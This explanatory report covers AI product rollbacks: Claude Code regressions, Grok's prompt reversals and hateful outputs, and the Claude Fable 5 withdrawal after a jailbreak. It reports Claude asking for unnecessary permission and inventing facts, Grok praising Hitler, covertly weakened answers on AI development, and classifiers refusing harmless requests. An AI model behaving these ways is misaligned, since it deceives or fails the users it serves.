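Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. In the weeks before its release, Anthropic tuned Claude Code for the new model and added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words. The instruction also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, so Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were less wordy than the new model.

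Engineers found the harm through ablations, in which they compare evaluation scores with and without a single line of the system prompt and attribute the difference to that line. They used a broader set of evaluations than before the release, and one showed a drop of 3 per cent for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction in its 20 April release.

A difference this small is easy to miss, because a developer needs roughly 3,800 independent runs of each version to distinguish a success rate of 67 per cent from one of 70 with the usual statistical confidence. With only 200 runs of each, chance alone would often produce a bigger gap. Chance could also have produced a drop in one evaluation out of many, although this is less likely because the drop appeared with both models. In any case, Anthropic risked little by deleting two sentences.

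The postmortem attributes the harm to the instruction "in combination with other prompt changes". Removal tests can detect two lines that are harmful only together, because deleting either one raises the score. They can miss two lines that each cause the same harm, because the remaining line still causes it. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after Anthropic announced the reversion. The wording he quoted, "short and concise", differs from the deleted instruction, so Anthropic had probably kept an older line with a similar purpose. He reported better answers after adding a script to counter it, but did not publish a measured comparison.

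Anthropic did not explain how the limit made the code worse. Claude may use the text between tool calls to state what it has found and what it will do next. If so, having to fit this into 25 words could make it leave out a check that would have exposed a mistake.

### One complaint with several causes

The changes affected different people at different times. In the last days of March, a Max subscriber who had kept the default effort setting would have had shallower answers throughout, and Claude would also have become forgetful after a session sat idle for a long time. A subscriber who had set high effort by hand and never left a session idle would have noticed neither problem. By the postmortem's dates, only the first two changes overlapped, for 12 days. However, Pro and Max subscribers kept medium effort for longer on the older models, so some of them also had both medium effort and the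 length limit in April.

Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff reproduced the faults. It could immediately rule out the API and the software that runs the models, an improvement on 2025, when it had taken weeks to trace faults in that software.

Users' evidence was extensive but hard to interpret. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed more than 6,800 sessions with nearly 235,000 tool calls. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she found Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission about ten times a day, which it had never done before early March. InfoQ adds that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first.

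Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, answered her analysis in early April. Part of the analysis relied on a setting that hid Claude's reasoning from users. He explained that the setting affected only the display, and that saved sessions would contain no reasoning even when Claude had thought at length. But he confirmed two changes that could have reduced thinking: the medium default, and adaptive thinking, which since 9 February had let the model decide how long to think.

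The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes, although Cherny had found evidence that it contributed. In another reply, he said he had read five transcripts from a user whose sessions were already set to high effort. Claude had not reasoned on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while its answers after deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested a setting that forced a fixed amount of thinking while the team investigated. Opus 4.7 no longer supports fixed amounts, so users who moved to that model lost this option. Laurenzo said the decline began around February, before any of the three changes, and adaptive thinking may explain the earlier part of it.

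### Two reversions and one repair

Anthropic reverted the effort setting by restoring the old value and the length limit by deleting two sentences. It repaired the idle-session bug with a new change instead of rolling back. Returning to the version of 25 March would have removed every other improvement since then, and engineers did not know which change to undo until they had found the cause. Once they had, the repair was presumably about as quick as a reversion and kept the saving for people who resumed old sessions.

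Claude Code runs on the user's computer, so a fix reaches only users who install the new version. An Anthropic account quoted in Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* therefore told users that the faults were fixed in version 2.1.116 and later.

Anthropic could revert a change to the harness quickly when the damage was easy to count. On 15 April it limited how often Claude Code retried certain failed requests, and it removed the limit the next day because more requests were failing outright during overloads. Worse answers are harder to count than failed requests because they produce no error message and usually look like any other answer.

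### Criticism of the delay

*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on 14 April, nine days before the postmortem. By then Anthropic had repaired the idle-session bug and restored high effort for some customers, and was about to introduce the length limit. Nolan's second article, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, describes users who felt "gaslit" because the company had first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said that "a month to get this out is crummy". He had told Forbes that his team measured a 47 per cent fall in the quality of Claude's code. That is far more than the 3 per cent in Anthropic's removal test, but the two figures measure different things, and Kennedy's covers a period with several faults at once.

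LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident, not just a detailed explanation weeks later. The charge of silence doesn't fit the change to the effort setting, which Anthropic had announced and Cherny had discussed in public, but it is fair for the other two changes. Even a short notice in March that Anthropic was investigating reports of worse answers would have alerted programmers to check Claude's work more carefully, without committing the company to an explanation.

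Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but attributed the faults to specific technical causes. It wrote in the postmortem, "We never intentionally degrade our models". This can be true of the models without covering the product around them, since Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse answers when it lowered the default effort. Both this change and the clearing of old reasoning saved computation, time and part of users' allowances, so the savings alone don't establish why Anthropic made the changes.

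On 23 April, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits. The reset gave them a fresh allowance for the current period but did not restore what the caching fault had used up in the weeks before.

### The changes to Anthropic's testing

Anthropic announced several remedies in the postmortem:

- More of its staff would use the same build of Claude Code as the public.
- It would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, continue the removal tests, and apply instructions written for one model only to that model.
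- Any change that might reduce intelligence would go through a soak period, a broader set of evaluations and a gradual release.
- It would explain product decisions on a new X account, @ClaudeDevs, and in discussions on GitHub.

During a soak period, a developer runs a finished change for a set time before releasing it more widely, so that slow or rare faults have time to appear. This could have caught the idle-session bug, which no quick test could trigger, if enough people using the build left sessions open and nothing suppressed the fault. Using the public build would not have been enough, because the display experiment hid the bug there too. A soak period would have helped less with the length limit, which Anthropic had already tested for weeks with evaluations that were too narrow.

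The lower effort setting was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic had measured the loss in advance but misjudged how much it mattered to users. A gradual release would have helped only if the company had compared complaints, or success on hard tasks, between users on the old and new defaults.

### Later changes to idle sessions and effort

Anthropic has continued to adjust both settings. Version 2.1.117, which restored high effort for Pro and Max subscribers, also began to offer a summary when a user resumed a large old session, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*. In late May, Anthropic set the default effort for the new Opus 4.8 to high, one level below the default for Opus 4.7, and recommended xhigh for harder tasks.

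According to Anthropic's changelog, the company extended automatic summaries to its desktop app and the VS Code editor on 30 October 2026. If a conversation of more than 200,000 tokens is left idle, Claude Code summarises it and uses the summary for the next message if the cache has expired by then. This saves more than removing old reasoning did, but a summary can also omit the reason for an earlier decision.

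A smaller regression resembled the one in March. Version 2.1.288 had included a fix that preserved Claude's earlier reasoning when users resumed conversations begun in version 2.1.286 or earlier. On 4 November Anthropic removed the fix and, unlike in March, warned users the same day that Claude Code could now drop that reasoning. The removal affects only those older conversations, and the changelog gives no reason for it.

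## xAI's reversals of Grok's instructions in 2025

Three times in 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, removed instructions that had made its chatbot Grok give politically slanted or hateful answers. In February and May, according to xAI, someone changed Grok's system prompt without approval, and in July a change to other code accidentally brought back old instructions. Anthropic, by contrast, had tested its length limit for Claude Code for weeks before releasing it.

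Grok runs in xAI's app and on the social network X, which xAI also owns. When people tag @grok in a post on X, the bot replies publicly, so other users can read and share its mistakes.

| Episode (2025) | Change took effect (Pacific time) | Faulty answers stopped | Cause, according to xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Not published | By 23 February | An employee edited the prompt without asking |
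| May | 14 May, 3:15 a.m. | 14 May or the next morning | An unauthorized edit to the prompt |
| July | 7 July, about 11 p.m. | 8 July, 3:13 p.m., when xAI disabled the bot | A code change added old instructions |

### Two edits without approval

About a week after Grok 3's release, a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of its instructions. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes the line that drew attention, which told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok had previously named both men when people asked who spread the most misinformation. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reproduced the censored answer once, but by the morning of 23 February Grok was naming Trump again.

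Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reverted it as soon as users objected. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his view that "the system is working as it should" because xAI left its prompts open. That description was generous, because users had to coax the prompt out of the model, and the prompt included an order never to display it, as The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump, gets briefly censored* (2025) pointed out. Babuschkin said the order was meant to keep the model from quoting its instructions by accident.

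Removing the line may not have fully restored the old answers. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump in April tests, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training. Different search results could also explain the change.

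The May edit was much more conspicuous. From 14 May, Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and pets with remarks on "white genocide", the unfounded claim that South Africa's white farmers are victims of a genocide. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", and Grok again brought up "white genocide". She told Newsday (2025) that the answers made such similar points that someone must have "hard-coded" them, and probably meant them to appear less often.

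xAI gave the time of the edit as 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, but did not say when it reversed it. Users noticed the replies that afternoon, and by Thursday morning the answers had changed, according to CNBC (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the remarks stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them. Newsday also dates the fixes to Wednesday, in which case the edit was in force for less than 21 hours.

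xAI explained itself late on Thursday. In the statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints in full, it said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person or publish the wording. It promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
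- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to faults that automated systems missed.

On the day of that statement, Grok also expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, saying that numbers can be "manipulated for political narratives". xAI blamed the same unauthorized edit, according to DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. If so, either part of the edit was still active or the answer came from a conversation that xAI had not yet corrected. The ordinary prompt could also have contributed. Newsday found that the version published that Thursday described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and unwilling to defer blindly to "mainstream authority or media". By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream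 academic sources to answer questions about the Holocaust.

### Why a prompt is quick to change and easy to leave unreviewed

A developer can change a model's system prompt without training or reloading the model, so an edit or its reversal applies from the next request. OpenAI relied on this speed for its GPT-4o stopgap in April.

The same convenience makes it easier to skip review. New weights take many people and a lot of computing time to produce, and nobody can read them, so developers expect to test them. One employee can edit a prompt in minutes, and reading the edit can seem like enough of a check, though it does not show how a model will apply the instruction in thousands of different conversations. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute as saying that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these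 systems respond".

xAI's own description of its testing shows the difference. Before it connects a new model to the bot on X, it first evaluates the model alone. It then tests the model together with the bot's system prompt and tools, against the kinds of people who use X. xAI did not say whether it repeats these tests when only the prompt changes, or only the code that assembles the prompt.

Access controls can require an employee to get approval for an edit, but the developer still has to test the edit offline on real posts to find out what it does. For a short prompt, the test might take an hour, which is a small delay for a change that reaches every user at once.

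### The old instructions of July

In early July xAI deliberately changed Grok's instructions. Musk had complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. That weekend the company added two lines to the published prompt, instructing Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them.

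On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism and called itself "MechaHitler". Some users also got it to write violent rape narratives. xAI disabled the bot on X that afternoon. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok stopped giving text answers first and continued to produce images for a while.

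xAI did not blame the lines it had published. In a statement issued on the night of 11 to 12 July, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, it traced the fault to a change at about 11 p.m. on 7 July in code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model receives a request. The change had unintentionally attached a set of deprecated instructions, which xAI no longer meant to use. They were active for 16 hours. xAI called the fault "independent of the underlying language model" and said that no other service using its models was affected.

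xAI ran ablations to find the harmful wording, as Anthropic later did for Claude Code, and named three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the response. The last was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the answer engaging.

Each of these passages might do little harm alone. But if someone posts a bigoted joke and asks Grok for its opinion, the first passage removes a reason to hold back, the second favours an answer in the same tone, and the third discourages a dull refusal. According to xAI, the passages led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech.

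xAI could not quickly revert the prompt at first because it did not yet know which text was at fault. Disabling the bot stopped the harm before xAI had found the cause. xAI then deleted the old instructions, removed the code that had attached them and restructured the system. It also replayed the threads that had produced the offensive replies to check that they no longer did. Grok was posting again by the time Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported the apology.

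### Whether the model was at fault

xAI had first given a different explanation. In a post on 8 July, quoted in CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*, it spoke of updating the model "where training could be improved". The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". An early statement can simply be wrong, but outsiders have no logs with which to check the later one.

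The best outside support for xAI comes from a New York Times experiment, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, adding the system prompts xAI had used at different times. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok refused to choose with the 16 May prompt but named the left with the early July prompt. A version for businesses without these prompts gave much more neutral answers. Instructions alone could therefore change Grok's political answers considerably, though not reliably in one direction. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that by 11 July answers to more than half the questions had moved right and about a third had moved left.

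The experiment did not test the antisemitic replies. TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) reports that the historian Angus Johnston disputed xAI's account of those replies on Bluesky. He said that Grok had introduced the antisemitism in one of the most widely shared examples, where nobody in the thread had posted anything bigoted before and several users objected without effect. His example contradicts the idea that Grok only echoed extremists. It is compatible with the rest of xAI's explanation, since Grok could follow an instruction to be engaging and unafraid to offend without having a bigoted post to copy.

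The published lines are another possible cause. eWeek noted that the offensive posts seemed to have begun only after the prompt updates between Sunday and Tuesday, which included both the published edit and the hidden one. Any antisemitic reply from before 11 p.m. on Monday would mean that the upstream change was not the only cause. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday as well, so the recovery doesn't distinguish between the two causes either.

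xAI is probably right that instructions triggered the outburst, because it began and ended too abruptly for a gradual change in the weights. But the weights determine what a model does with an instruction to be blunt. Mahadevan pointed out that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, which contain plenty of conspiracy theories. A model with firmer habits of refusal might have become rude under the same instructions without praising Hitler. xAI could have tested this by giving the three passages to other companies' models, or published the results of its removal tests. It reported neither.

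### What came back after the reversal

xAI released Grok 4, which it had planned before the incident, on 9 July, and the "MechaHitler" name soon returned through web search. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison, the new model had no surname, so when someone asked for one it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week and answered with that name. xAI had deleted the instructions, but what people had written about them was still online, where a model that searches the web can pick up its predecessor's mistakes.

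Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions. Its prompt did not tell it to do this, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and so looked for its maker's. The fault was in the model's behaviour, but xAI again changed the prompt. It described the change, which required answers to come from "independent analysis", as a mitigation.

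On 15 July xAI restored the permission to make "politically incorrect" claims, a week after removing it. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the line in Grok 4's published instructions. The accounts of that month describe no repeat of the 8 July outburst. This is only weak evidence for xAI's claim that the hidden instructions caused that outburst, because the model and other parts of its prompt had also changed.

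### Published prompts as an outside check

The safeguards promised in May were only partly working in July. xAI was publishing prompts, so reporters and commenters on GitHub could see and criticise the new lines before the bot went offline. But Willison found, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that the passage about not being afraid to offend does not appear in the published history. xAI copied its prompts to the public site by hand, and anyone who relied on that site on 8 July would have read a different prompt from the one in use.

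xAI had promised to review prompt edits, but that review may not have covered the July change because it was a change to code. Someone could have approved it without seeing any new instruction. xAI did not say who had reviewed the change, only that the company had since added monitoring and pre-release checks.

The round-the-clock team did not prevent a long delay. xAI says it noticed the bad responses on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately. Even if it noticed them just before noon, the bot kept answering for more than three hours before xAI disabled it. The company said it did so because of "increased abusive usage", which suggests that it had at first hoped to fix the fault while the bot was still running.

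xAI has nevertheless continued to publish its prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that xAI regularly released prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, as well as text it adds to API requests. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps but not, according to Willison, the descriptions of their tools. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. The European Union's code of practice for AI calls for signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but the report can be out of date within a day if the prompt changes.

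Public prompts let outsiders rerun old instructions and measure their effect, as the New York Times did, but they cannot reveal an edit that the developer leaves out. Willison recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, which would have exposed the edits of February and May. To expose July's as well, xAI would have to publish the complete instructions as the model receives them, after all the other code has run, leaving out only users' own posts.

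## Whole models withdrawn: Claude Fable 5, Gemma and WizardLM-2

Withdrawing a whole model also takes away everything it did well. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, to comply with an order from the US government. It could cut off every user within hours because the model ran only on its own servers and those of its cloud partners. Google and a team of Microsoft researchers each withdrew access to a model after the public had downloaded its weights, so people who had the files could keep using them.

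Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to a small number of vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending critical software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two differ in their safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has extra classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for risky material on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier detects such material in one of Anthropic's apps, the app passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and tells the user. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason, but customers can opt in to the same fallback.

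### Hidden limits on AI development

At launch, Anthropic treated requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, differently from requests on other subjects. When its safeguards detected such a request, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful without telling the user. The original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), specified that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model for these requests. Anthropic's methods included modifying the prompt, fine-tuning a small number of weights, and adding steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that push a model's internal calculations towards or away from a behaviour.

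Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but only in a paragraph of a 319-page document. Its stated reason was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to the original wording quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would weaken the responses to at least 30 per cent of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, the figure would be at least 3 per cent.

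Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, as calling it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared that the limits would hold back people who develop AI for medical research.

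Some of these critics objected to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. Anthropic kept the restriction, but by 10 June it had told Goldman that it would make the limits visible, and it apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". It amended the system card on 11 June. Requests about frontier model development now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity do.

The change matters to anyone who tests models, because an engineer who sees a block can switch to another tool, while one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may use it in a working system or conclude that Fable 5 is bad at the task. Someone whose harmless request triggered the hidden safeguard by mistake would have had no reason to report it. Anthropic presumably hid the limits because a competitor who sees a block can rephrase the request until it passes. But it had described the limits in a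 public document, so a determined competitor would have known to look for them.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes a letter, obtained by Bloomberg, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

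The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, because US export law treats giving a foreign person access to controlled technology as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, since an address indicates a user's rough location but not their nationality. A single API account may also serve thousands of a business customer's employees or clients. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, which could have kept some of them from testing a fix.

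Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) named no replacement and told customers only that its other models remained available. Opus 4.8 was the obvious choice because it already handled the requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. Most customers had used Fable 5 for three days at most, so they probably still had a working setup for an older model. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software could face an interruption, and software that automatically adopts a developer's newest model was especially at risk. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to look for aliases and fallback rules that still pointed to either model.

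| Access | Suspended (2026) | Restored (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps and API | 12 June | From 1 July |
| Fable 5 on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | 12 June | Soon after 1 July |
| Mythos 5 for selected US organisations | 12 June | After government approval on 26 June |
| Mythos 5 for other Glasswing partners | 12 June | Still under discussion on 30 June |

### How serious the weakness was

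The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary about it on 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

Officials believed the jailbreak gave the public access to capabilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, argued that such a bypass could hardly be minor, since Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

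Anthropic denied that the technique had exposed any ability unique to Mythos. After comparing Fable 5's results in Amazon's report with those of other models, it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8. It classed the finding as minor because the technique unlocked only one narrow behaviour, which the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

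Anthropic and Sacks disagreed partly because they judged severity differently. Anthropic asked how much an attacker would gain compared with using tools already on the market. Sacks was more concerned that someone had breached the barrier between the public model and Mythos, and a first breach may be a sign that others will follow even if it yields little. The two sides also disagreed about whether the jailbreak had released Mythos-level abilities, which more tests could settle.

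On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case on that factual question. It named the models it had compared, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the report, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Dozens of other security experts signed a letter against the ban. The government published no technical findings. However, Anthropic had an interest in the result, and it had given Moussouris the report. Officials also had to decide within about a day, before anyone had completed the comparison.

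Accounts of the negotiations conflict even more. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) gives his version in full. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to remove Fable 5 within 90 minutes. An official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the administration had tried to stop the model's release, but Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved it. None of these claims comes with a document that would let an outsider judge which account is right.

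The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion contributed to the order, it would explain why Lutnick restricted foreign nationals in particular, since Americans could use the jailbreak just as well.

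### What came back on 1 July

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide in its own products the next day, after nearly three weeks out of service. An official had initially said that the model must stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. In the end, Anthropic also changed the model's safeguards.

With the government's help, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and the old ones, which were in place when Lutnick signed his letter. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

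The drawback was that Fable 5 now refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and the apps sent these to Opus 4.8. When abuse is rare, even an accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless requests. If 100 of every million requests were abusive, a classifier that caught 99 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would block 99 abusive requests and nearly 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic did not publish the actual false-alarm rate, but it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign.

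Within days, some users complained that the model had become worse. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that they found basic biology questions blocked and programming more restricted. Anthropic announced changes only to the safeguards, so the weights were probably the same as in June. Pinning Fable 5's identifier would not have avoided the new classifier.

Subscribers also faced a new limit on use. Anthropic at first let them spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic later extended the included access to 12 July. The limit was unrelated to security, but it was another difference from the June service for anyone who had planned work around it.

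To make a similar dispute less likely, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, and how easy they are to find. The first criterion reflects Anthropic's position in the June dispute. A government concerned mainly with whether safeguards can be bypassed might still reach a different conclusion from the same scores.

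### Why nobody can recall open weights

Every request to Fable 5 passed through a machine that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners controlled. By contrast, people can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Their copies work without contacting the publisher, so the publisher cannot switch them off.

Google releases Gemma as a family of open-weight models and also offered it through AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. Around the start of November 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented a serious accusation against her. Google said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for factual questions. The removal made casual visitors less likely to mistake an invention for a fact, but it did not fix the model, and the weights stayed available to developers.

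Microsoft's WizardLM-2 team published the model's weights in April 2024 and took them down shortly afterwards, explaining that it had missed required toxicity testing, which measures how often a model produces abusive or hateful text. By then other people had downloaded the files, and some republished them. The missed test does not show that WizardLM-2 was unusually toxic. But if a later test had found a serious fault, the team could not have taken the model back from people who had copies.

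Deleting a download page only prevents new downloads from that page. Anyone who already has the file can republish it, and the publisher then has to find and remove each new copy. Searching for identical files also misses altered versions, which users routinely make by compressing the weights to fit smaller computers, fine-tuning them for a new task or merging them with another model. These versions may still contain the original fault.

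The publisher can still reduce the harm by asking the large hosting sites to remove copies, which makes the model harder for casual searchers to find. It can't always insist, because some permissive licences are irrevocable. It can also explain the fault publicly and list the digital fingerprints of the affected files, so that companies can check whether they are running one. The most useful step is to publish a repaired version under the same name, because many users will switch to a better model voluntarily. None of these measures will stop someone who wants the faulty version because of its fault.

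A publisher of open weights therefore has to finish its safety tests before release. It can also offer the model through its own servers for a few weeks first, when withdrawal is still possible, and release the weights only if no serious fault appears.

The permanence of open weights also protects users. A company running a downloaded model on its own machines would not have lost service on a Friday evening, as Fable 5's customers did. Researchers can compare old versions of an open model years later, which they cannot do with the April 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The suspension of Fable 5 made this argument more attractive abroad. *Fable's Return and Fallout* suggests that countries that see the US government cut off a leading model have a strong incentive to develop their own or turn to less restrictive suppliers.

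### Legal powers to order a withdrawal

The US government had no law written for withdrawing an AI model, so it used export controls, apparently for the first time against a particular frontier model. Experts on export law cited in eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* doubted that the government had the authority to do this, and the controls ended before anyone had settled the question. Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models, which deliberately avoided licensing. Yet when Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*.

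Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Brad Carson of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, also accepted that the government might have to block a model in extraordinary situations, but thought this decision had not followed clear rules.

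The European Union has a procedure closer to what they describe. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission can first demand information from a developer. Article 92 then lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Under Article 93, it can request remedies.

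According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a developer comply with its legal obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It may request that a developer reduce a risk only if it has found, in an evaluation under Article 92, serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole Union. The clause on withdrawal does not repeat this condition, so the Commission might be able to act faster in an emergency. Before any request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer its own remedy.

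The Commission can fine developers that do not comply with a request. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine for obstructing an investigation at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. An order under Article 93 would be easier to carry out than Lutnick's because it would concern a model's availability in the EU, so a developer could block users by location and keep serving everyone else.

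Article 93 would achieve much less against a model like WizardLM-2. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence does not exempt the developer of a model with systemic risk. The Commission could therefore order the developer to stop distributing the weights, but the developer could not retrieve the copies that other people had made.

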